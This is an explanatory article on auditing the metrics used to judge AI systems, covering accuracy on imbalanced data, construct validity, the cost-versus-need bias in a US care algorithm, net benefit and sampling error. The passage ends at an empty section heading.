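# Auditing the evaluation metrics used to judge AI system performance

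## What does it mean to audit a metric rather than a model or its data?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system's behaviour into a number used to judge the system. The best-known metric is accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool based on its accuracy figure, and a regulator may approve or reject the tool based on the same figure. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of systems it classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act specifies neither the level nor the metric.

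A metric audit is an independent examination of how an evaluation metric was chosen, validated and monitored. Most AI auditing examines other things. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists source code, training data and model quality as the subjects of internal audits, and datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs as the subjects of external ones. Neither list includes the metric, so an auditor working from them can easily take it as given and ask only whether the system performs well on it.

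### From purpose to decision

A score comes near the end of a chain of choices. Suppose a medical body wants a language model, instead of people, to sort through thousands of abstracts for a guideline. The purpose is a guideline that misses no important evidence. The construct, meaning the quality the metric should capture, is skill at telling relevant studies from irrelevant ones. Nobody can observe that skill directly, so the evaluators use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, which here is agreement with human reviewers who read the same abstracts. The reviewers' include-or-exclude labels become the reference standard, the answers that count as correct (AI developers usually say "ground truth"). A formula reduces all the agreements and disagreements to one figure. A threshold sets how high the figure has to be, and then someone decides whether the model may screen unaided.

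Social scientists have worked on the middle of this chain for decades, trying to measure things like democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their schemes to generative AI. It runs from a loose background concept to an explicit definition, then to the instruments that apply the definition, and finally to the measurements. They separate the definition from the instruments so that people without technical knowledge can debate it. If the concept is "text that demeans social groups", members of those groups can argue about whether the definition should cover slurs without knowing how classifiers work. If the definition exists only in the scoring code, few people other than engineers can examine it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who mistake a metric for the thing it quantifies can no longer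 ask whether the two match.

A metric can fail at several points even when the model and its data are sound. One common failure is using a metric borrowed from research that doesn't suit the application's purpose. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evaluations that rank learning algorithms from evaluations that predict what a model will do in a particular application. It examined 200 papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences and found that most of the popular metrics in them did little to separate one type of error from another. That may be tolerable when comparing algorithms, but in a clinic, a missed tumour has very different consequences from a needless biopsy.

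The reference standard can fail too, even when qualified people produced it. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) defines it as the best available method for telling whether a condition is present, but that method may still be poor. In hiring, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains, developers may train a model on people labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate" and then measure its accuracy against those labels. A score of 95% means 95% agreement with whoever did the labelling. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools, all with high reported accuracy against expert labels. None met expectations in practice. The managers traced the problem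 to the labels, which recorded what experts had concluded but not how unsure they were. A data audit could have confirmed that every label was present, correctly entered and the work of a qualified person without revealing that uncertainty.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer would be. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, encountered this problem with motion-capture software that infers a person's skeleton. The length of a forearm might mean the length of a bone, which no one can see, or the distance between two points on the skin, which can change with the position of the arm. An auditor who treats a tape measurement as the truth will count every difference from it as a software error.

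The threshold gets less attention than it should, probably because it looks like a mere setting. It can mean either the pass mark for the overall score or the cut-off inside a system that turns its graded outputs into actions. UK police face searches show how much the cut-off can matter. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that one algorithm, at the setting police use, returned a correct match in more than 99% of searches where the person was in the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That figure excludes searches where the person is absent, when a false match can do the most harm. Police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that their system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased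 facial recognition technology* reports. They ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%, according to police documents described by DESIblitz. Changing the cut-off required no change to the algorithm or its training data, so an audit of either could have missed the whole episode. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the police did and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

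### The basic measures, and 10,000 documents

Most metrics for yes-or-no systems are calculated from four counts. In document screening, a true positive (TP) is a relevant document that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a relevant document that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an irrelevant document that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is an irrelevant document that it does not flag. A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

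Suppose 400 of 10,000 documents are relevant. One system, the empty screener, marks every document irrelevant. Another, the working screener, flags 800, 320 of which are relevant.

| Measure | What it asks | Formula | Empty screener | Working screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | What share of the relevant documents did the system flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | What share of the irrelevant documents did it leave alone? | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% |
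| Positive predictive value (precision) | What share of the flagged documents is relevant? | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined, 0/0 | 40% |
| Accuracy | What share of all documents did it class correctly? | (TP + TN) / all | 96% | 94.4% |

The empty screener wins on accuracy. It gets 9,600 easy cases right and pays only 400 errors for finding nothing at all.

The working screener's positive predictive value is much lower than its specificity because relevant documents are rare. Wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,600 irrelevant documents yields 480 false alarms, more than the 320 relevant documents it finds. If 2,000 of the 10,000 documents were relevant, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 correct flags and 400 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 80%. A buyer who sees a positive predictive value in a brochure therefore needs to know how common relevant documents were in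 the seller's test.

Two more measures apply to systems that give each document a score. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked relevant document scores higher than a randomly picked irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs, so it does not measure how many relevant documents the system misses at the cut-off in use. Calibration is how closely the system's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. If a system is well calibrated, about 30% of the documents it gives a 30% chance of being relevant are relevant.

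Calibration can also make a useless system look good. If the empty screener gives every document a 4% chance of relevance and flags only those above 50%, it flags nothing, and its accuracy is still 96%. Its probabilities are exactly right on average, since 4% of the documents are relevant. Only its AUC of 0.5 shows that it can't distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, re-examined a comparison of 18 language models that screened articles for systematic reviews, studies that gather all the research on a question. In one review, gemma:7b classified 4,496 articles, 172 of them relevant. It found none of the 172 but scored 96.17% for accuracy. Another model, llama3.1:8b, found 82 relevant articles and scored 91.80%. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy would have picked gemma:7b. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss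 a melanoma app that may have the same problem. Its advertised accuracy of 99.8% is close to what a program could get across the general population by telling everyone they are healthy.

### What the auditor of the metric asks

An auditor of the data would check the 10,000 documents and find nothing wrong. The labels are correct, there are no duplicates, none of the test documents leaked into the training set, and the 4% share of relevant documents matches the archive they came from. Because that share is so small, the empty screener can score 96% by marking every document irrelevant. On an artificial test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, it would score 50%, and somebody would notice. An auditor of the model would rerun the system, get 96% again, and perhaps conclude that it is consistent.

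An auditor of the metric starts with the decision that depends on the score, and asks how serious a missed document is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy treats them as equally serious. Suppose instead that a miss counts *r* times as much as a false alarm. The empty screener's weighted error is then 400*r*, and the working screener's is 80*r* + 480, so the working screener is better when *r* exceeds 1.5. Madeyski and colleagues treat 10 as a plausible ratio for literature reviews, which would make the weighted error 4,000 for the empty screener and 1,280 for the working one.

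Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any single ratio between the harms of two kinds of error assumes one can weigh, say, a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds. The objection is reasonable, and the auditor can't settle the dispute. But reporting accuracy instead of naming a ratio amounts to using a ratio of one. This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is harder to defend than almost any ratio a doctor would give.

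The cost question belongs to the choice of metric, one of the three objects of a metric audit along with its validation and its monitoring in use. Under choice, the auditor also asks what a system with no skill would score, who set the pass mark, and whether the metric captures its construct at all (construct validity). Under validation, the auditor examines the evidence behind the score by asking who labelled the 400 documents, whether a second reader would have picked the same ones, how far the score would move on a fresh sample, and whether the developer could have raised it without improving the screening (gaming). Monitoring starts once the system is in use. Screening is hard to monitor because nobody reads the rejected documents, so the missed ones never lead to complaints. Unless someone regularly reads a sample of the rejects, the error that matters most will go undetected.

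*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the EU AI Act, divides accuracy failings along similar lines. It lists an unsuitable or missing metric, a missing pass mark ("better than baseline" does not count as one), evaluation only under laboratory conditions, and no live monitoring. A careful reader can usually spot the last three in the paperwork, but judging whether a metric is suitable takes more than that. A vendor could give the empty screener a pass mark of 95%, a field trial and a live dashboard, and it would still pass with a score of 96%.

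Some of the answers come from people outside the development team. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for developers about how they decided on their metrics. It also includes questions for an organisation's leaders about what baseline they compare the system with, who monitors it, and what would make them shut it down.

### Testing, validation, audit and certification

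People use "testing", "verification" and "validation" loosely, but what a clean report means depends on which one was done. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that international standards bodies share, defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure, such as running the empty screener on 10,000 documents and counting its correct answers. Verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true, as the claim of 96% is. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and the empty screener fails this check.

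In the same vocabulary, an audit means gathering information and judging objectively how far an object meets requirements that someone has specified beforehand. If the requirement is "accuracy of at least 95%", an honest and competent auditor will pass the empty screener. A metric audit therefore needs requirements about the metric itself, for example that the developer justify it against the consequences of each kind of error. Certification is a third party's statement that something has met the requirements, so any faults in the requirements carry over to it. The same statement from the maker is called a declaration.

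NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan from the US standards agency for a standard on AI evaluation, adds that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, while verification needs only the specification. A company that sells a general model can verify it, but will struggle to validate it for a hospital whose users and setting it doesn't know. Even NIST has not settled the terms, and it was still inviting comments on their definitions in August 2026, when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Banks use "model validation" to mean a check by people other than the model's developers. An auditor who reads that a vendor has "validated" its metric should therefore ask what the vendor means by the word.

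It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC calls an assessment first-party if the provider performs it, second-party if someone with an interest in using the product, such as a buyer, performs it, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An internal audit is still first-party when an outside consultant performs it under the company's control.

Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. But internal auditors can more easily ask the team why it picked accuracy. A third party often has little beyond the documentation, which makes the value judgements behind a metric harder to reconstruct, especially when a single figure combines several measures. Publishing the four counts would help a good deal, since anyone could then recompute every measure in the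 table above and apply their own cost ratio. Of the 27 further screening studies that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, six reported the counts in full, and another four gave enough detail to work them out.

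## How can an auditor tell whether the right metric was chosen?

A system can do very well at the wrong task, so a high score is no evidence that the metric was the right one. This happened with an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) determined the effects of predicting cost instead of need. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get.

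### Cost as a stand-in for need

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia. But the two groups had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores against cost, the outcome they predicted, would have found them well calibrated for both groups.

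Both findings hold because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in transport, work, trust in doctors or the doctors' own behaviour. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate the needs of Black patients, and predicting cost more accurately won't help. Average spending would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients were so much sicker that they cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540).

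To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
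|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone judging the three by how well they capture cost would choose the first, while someone judging them by how well they capture illness would choose the last. Choosing the last instead of the first nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

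Accounts of this study often cite a more dramatic pair of figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, which come from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present the figures as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, although no relabelled algorithm achieved that result.

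The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the prediction target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a defensible choice because the programme existed partly to save money, sick people cost more, and insurers have good records of what they pay. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Its evaluation couldn't expose the developers' assumption because the evaluators shared it.

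Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that basic checks cannot reveal a wrong label because they assume the label is correct. Someone has to state the ideal target, meaning what the decision-maker needs to know, and then test the scores against it. They recommend a chart with the algorithm's score on the horizontal axis, the best available measure of the ideal target on the vertical axis, and a separate line for each group. Where the lines separate, people in different groups have different needs despite having the same score.

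Software can help with the comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a tool called AEquity to the health-cost problem, using data from 1,024 patients to find the least biased of the same three outcomes. But a person had to think of counting chronic conditions before the tool could compare that outcome with the others.

### What counts as evidence of validity

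The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so some of the barriers that distort cost will also distort this count. An auditor needs a reason to consider it a better proxy than cost.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no single outcome fully captures a quality such as anxiety, a tester has to use a pattern of results to judge whether a test measures it. They called this construct validation. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale and with how tense the students' friends think they are, that supports the anxiety interpretation. A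 lack of correlation with the students' career aims would be evidence against ambition.

Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they checked the algorithm's scores against blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function as well as diagnoses. Each measure has its own flaws, but most of them supported the same conclusion.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that the accepted outcome used to validate a test may be a less accurate measure than the test itself. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, but they now trust a thermometer over their own sense of touch. So when a new metric's results differ from expert opinion, an auditor can't assume that the metric is wrong.

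Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a measure can miss its construct. It can leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can pick up things that don't belong (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history test is hard for pupils who read slowly. Health care cost fails as a measure of medical need in both ways. It omits untreated illness, and it depends partly on how easily patients can reach a clinic.

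Jacobs and Wallach brought this theory to machine learning in 2021. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jacobs and Wallach showed that common fairness metrics often conflate the idea of fairness with the formula that stands in for it. For instance, a developer can show that a hiring tool selects men and women at equal rates, but the calculation can't establish whether equal rates amount to fairness.

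The usual kinds of validity evidence look like this when applied to the care programme.

| Evidence | Question | Cost-based score as a measure of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | No. It leaves out untreated illness. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Partly. Sicker patients score higher, but a given score means more illness in Black patients. |
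| Discriminant | Is it distinct from measures of other things? | No. It also reflects access to care. |
| Criterion | Does it predict or match an accepted outcome? | Yes, if the outcome is cost. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients. |

Criterion evidence is the easiest kind for an AI developer to produce, since it requires only a set of labels and a correlation. In this case, it was also the only reassuring evidence.

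Theorists disagree about whether consequences belong on the list. Messick counted them as part of construct validity, but distinguished harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows from an accurate one. Only the first is a measurement problem. If an accurate measure of need gave one group more places in the programme, people might still object, but they would be objecting to the policy. Without this distinction, an auditor would have to blame the metric for every unequal result.

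### Starting from the claim

An auditor can't gather all this evidence for every metric, and often doesn't need to. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide how much is enough. It starts with the claim someone wants to base on a score, because the same score can support one claim but not another.

The auditor first writes down the claim and asks whether it concerns something directly measurable or a construct. "The model answers questions from this algebra textbook correctly" is directly measurable, whereas "the model is good at mathematical reasoning" is about a construct. The auditor then checks whether the evaluation measured what the claim is about. If it measured something else, such as performance on Mathematical Olympiad problems, the auditor asks how that result supports the claim. There may be direct evidence that models that do well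 on Olympiad problems also do well on the textbook. Or the argument may rely on a construct, inferring from the Olympiad results that the model reasons well, and from this that it will do well on the textbook. This argument needs more evidence because either inference could be wrong.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim being made. In every case, the test has to cover the relevant material and the result has to hold outside the test setting. If the claim is only about what the evaluation measured, this is usually enough. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, the auditor also needs criterion evidence, which shows that the evaluation result predicts that other measure. If the claim is about a construct, a quality that can't be measured directly, the auditor needs every kind of evidence in the table.

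Salaudeen and colleagues try this on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects, because experts wrote the questions, though some topics may be missing. It is weaker evidence that the model would pass a graduate exam, because the paper that introduced GPQA did not compare GPQA scores with exam results. It is weaker still as evidence of general reasoning, because a model might do well by remembering a lot of science, and nobody had checked the scores against other tests of reasoning.

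The care algorithm would have failed this procedure early. Its maker could truthfully claim that it predicted next year's costs, but the hospital claimed that it found the patients with the greatest needs, which nobody had measured. An auditor could have raised the problem without any data on race, just by asking whether the evaluation measured what the hospital claimed.

Even with good evidence, people must still decide whether to use a system. Salaudeen and colleagues advise those involved to agree beforehand how much risk they will accept, to demand stronger evidence where mistakes would do more harm, and to publish the decision with their reasons. For example, evidence of reasoning ability that is good enough for a puzzle game may be far too weak for medical triage.

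The procedure works less well for the broadest claims. Psychologists who study human intelligence have what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how abilities such as working memory relate to one another and to test results. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that nobody has made an explicit one for AI. An auditor therefore has no agreed way to check a claim like "this model reasons well" and will usually do better to ask for a narrower claim.

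Some measurement theorists would worry less about the construct. Lissitz and Samuelsen, whose work Salaudeen and colleagues draw on, argued in 2007 that a test should be judged by how useful it is for its purpose. If a score reliably predicts the outcome that matters, it may be valid for that use even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. That seems right for many commercial uses, but it depends entirely on choosing the right outcome, and the care programme used the wrong one.

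### Choosing a formula for clinical use

Once the construct and the reference standard are settled, there are still dozens of formulas to choose from. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) is a guide to choosing them for medical image analysis, by a large international group of experts. Its users first decide what type of problem they have, such as classifying a whole image, finding objects in it, or marking out regions pixel by pixel. They then describe the problem in a "fingerprint" that records, for example, how small the structures are, how rare each class is, whether some errors are worse than others, and how reliable the expert annotations are. Decision trees lead from the fingerprint to suitable metrics.

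The right metric depends on the type of problem. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 1,000 pixels and three of 10 pixels each, and a program outlines the large one perfectly but misses the others. The Dice score, a common measure of overlap, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), counted in pixels. Here it is 2,000 / 2,030, or 98.5%. But if the doctor needs to know how many lesions there are, the task is to find objects, and the program's sensitivity is 25% because it found one lesion out of four.

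In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 performance measures for models that predict a patient's risk. They checked whether each measure had a clear focus, either on purely statistical performance or on the quality of decisions, taking correct account of the harm from errors. They also checked whether it was proper, meaning that no model can have a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities.

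Accuracy often fails the second test. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose risk of a disease is above 20%, and every patient in a group has a 30% risk. A model that correctly estimates their risk at 30% flags them all, and its accuracy is 30%. A model that wrongly estimates their risk at 10% flags none, and its accuracy is 70%, even though it is the worse model. Accuracy is proper only when the cut-off is 50%, and few doctors would wait for a 50% risk before investigating a possible cancer.

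The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does not have this flaw. Lower scores are better, and for these patients the correct model averages 0.21 and the wrong one 0.25.

Seventeen of the 32 measures met both criteria. The only one that met neither was F1, a popular average of precision and recall that ignores true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

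### The exchange rate between errors

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for comparing prediction models in 2006, puts true and false positives on one scale. With *n* patients it is

TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the risk at which a doctor would be undecided about treating. The weight on false positives follows from that indecision. If a patient has a risk of exactly *p*, the chance of helping someone ill, *p*, times the benefit of doing so must equal the chance of treating someone healthy, 1 − *p*, times the harm of that. One false positive is therefore as bad as *p*/(1 − *p*) true positives are good. At *p* = 10% the weight is 1/9, so finding one ill patient is worth nine false alarms. At 20% it is worth four.

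Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a hospital has to choose between two classifiers with fixed outputs.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 60 |
| False positives | 200 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 91% |
| Net benefit at *p* = 10% | 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9 = 0.058 | 0.060 − 0.050 × 1/9 = 0.054 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 20% | 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/4 = 0.030 | 0.060 − 0.050 × 1/4 = 0.048 |

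A net benefit of 0.058 is equivalent to finding 58 of the ill patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does treating everybody when *p* is 10%, so both classifiers are better than either policy. Treating nobody would still have higher accuracy than A (90% versus 78%), for the same reason that the empty screener won.

A does better at 10% and B does better at 20%. Compared with B, A finds 20 more ill patients and raises 150 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra patient found. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who would accept more than 7.5 false alarms to find one more patient, which corresponds to a *p* below about 11.8%. An auditor can't determine from the data whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on what the illness does to people, how unpleasant the follow-up is, and who pays for it.

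The auditor must ask who chose the threshold probability *p*, which sets how heavily false positives count against true positives, and when they chose it. A vendor who picks *p* after seeing the results can make either classifier score higher. Decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over a range of *p* values, makes this harder to hide, but someone still has to decide which part of the range applies.

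The right metric can differ between two uses in the same hospital. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* contrasts the care programme with emergency triage. A quick first look at a patient takes few resources, so a triage tool should allow many false alarms to avoid missing a critical case. Places in the care programme are scarce, so giving one to the wrong patient deprives another patient of it.

But net benefit can't correct for a bad reference standard. If the hospital had counted expensive patients as the true positives, it could have calculated net benefit correctly and still sent help to the wrong people.

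### The model and the system around it

All these figures describe a model's output, but patients are affected by what the whole organisation does with it. Doctors in the care programme could use their own judgement, so Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether they had corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rates, would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors had corrected only a small part of the bias, which no metric of the model alone could have shown.

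Metrics for whole systems are rare. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, from papers found up to early 2024. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) report that only 3% covered the full system. They point out that aviation auditors must test the whole system for system-level faults, and that few AI audits do the same. Of the 58 documents they found on auditing how AI systems fit together, almost two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

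Model-level metrics are still useful for locating the cause of a problem once a system-level measure has revealed it, but it is a mistake to offer one kind of metric as evidence for the other. If a buyer claims that "this tool will get help to the sickest patients", testing that claim requires measuring who gets help.

### Automating the choice

People often choose metrics with little thought. A 2024 survey by Schmidtova and colleagues of 110 papers on computer-generated text found no rationale for 77% of the uses of automatic metrics. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the accounting firm PwC that is designed to supply the missing reasoning.

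Litmus reads a product's source code and has a language model map its components and how each could fail. It then asks the people who run the product about anything the code leaves open, such as whether an answer of "insufficient evidence" counts as a failure or as proper caution. A rise in such answers should trigger an alarm in the first case, and a fall should in the second. Litmus then puts each proposed metric through a further round of automated checks and records its reasons for keeping those it keeps. On one product, this stage rejected 11 of 77 candidates, including measures of document search for a component that did no searching.

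Gupta and colleagues compared Litmus's metrics with those of four other automated methods on three products, measuring how well the scores correlated with separate judgements of quality. Litmus did best on all three. Its lead was clear on a system that answers scientific questions, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.47 for the next best method. Its lead was slight on two financial auditing tools (0.53 against 0.47, and 0.39 against 0.36), where the judgements of quality came from a language model. PwC already uses Litmus in client projects, but Gupta and colleagues have not shown that the answers people give change which metrics Litmus produces, or that those metrics are better than ones chosen by hand.

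The written reasons for the metrics may be more useful to an auditor than the metrics themselves. But a tool that asks people what they want to measure depends on them knowing the answer. In the *Playbook*'s illustration, the head of the team using a cost-prediction algorithm calls it a "risk engine" and is puzzled when asked what it predicts. Litmus might find the cost variable in the code, but only someone who understands the programme could tell that it is the wrong variable.

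### Who gets to choose

Some critics think all of this leaves out the main issue. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that what a system should predict is a political choice, which the institution has usually made before an auditor arrives. The auditor then checks the system against a target that those affected never agreed to, and the audit gives that choice authority in the eyes of the public. They call this "bias laundering". They want audits to establish who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits from it and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision.

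The argument applies to nearly every choice in this section. Someone decided to use cost as a measure of need, and someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. Those decisions can't be settled with better statistics, and an auditor has no mandate to make them. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or the communities affected. They say an audit can make the choice visible and assign responsibility for it.

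The care algorithm suggests that making the choice of metric visible may not be enough to let people contest it. The use of cost was already public, since the Society of Actuaries had published its comparison in 2016, three years before Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias. A comparison with an alternative label then changed matters by showing that it would nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group. An auditor who records only that "management selected cost as the target" has made the choice visible. To give anyone grounds to contest it, the report also has to name who made the choice, what else they could have measured, and which people would have been selected instead.

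## How is it shown that a metric's numbers can be relied on?

The care programme used the wrong measure, but even a metric that measures the right thing can produce numbers that change for reasons unrelated to the system. An auditor needs to know by how much. Laboratories check a balance by weighing one object several times to see whether the readings repeat, then weighing an object of known mass to see whether the readings are correct. An AI score needs both checks, and more can go wrong with it because it depends on which test items someone picked, on a system that may answer differently each time, on labels that people wrote, and often on a second AI model that does the grading.

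### Sampling error

Suppose a system gets 400 of 500 test questions right, a score of 80%. If the questions are independent random draws from all those the test is meant to represent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

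Luck can shift scores a lot on small benchmarks. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, that varied the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, a score of 77% has a margin of error of almost 6 points.

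The formula understates the margin of error when items are related. A test might ask five questions about each of 100 documents, and a system that misreads a document may get all five wrong. If related items come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The margin widens from 3.5 to 5.2 points, as if the test had 227 questions instead of 500. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation* (2024) found such correlations in major benchmarks and showed that allowing for them can change how models rank.

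How analysts handle the grouping can also change how conclusive a result looks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's comments were more often factually correct than GPT-5.2's. This difference had a p-value of 0.046 when the researchers compared the reviewers paper by paper, and below 0.001 when they modelled individual comments with an adjustment for each paper. Both methods are legitimate, so an auditor should ask which one the researchers treated as their main analysis, which in this study was the paper-by-paper comparison.

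Comparing two systems on the same questions narrows the interval. Suppose system A gets 400 of the 500 right and system B gets 385, a gap of 3 points. If they had taken separate tests, the margin on that gap would be about 5.1 points, and the gap could easily be luck. But suppose they took the same test, and both got 375 questions right and both missed 90. Of the other 35, only A got 25 right and only B got 10 right. The margin on the gap is now 2.3 points, so A's lead is probably real. If a vendor publishes only the two averages, no one else can do this calculation, so an auditor has good reason to demand results for each item.

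In the United States, reporting this kind of uncertainty is becoming official advice. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

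### More questions or more runs

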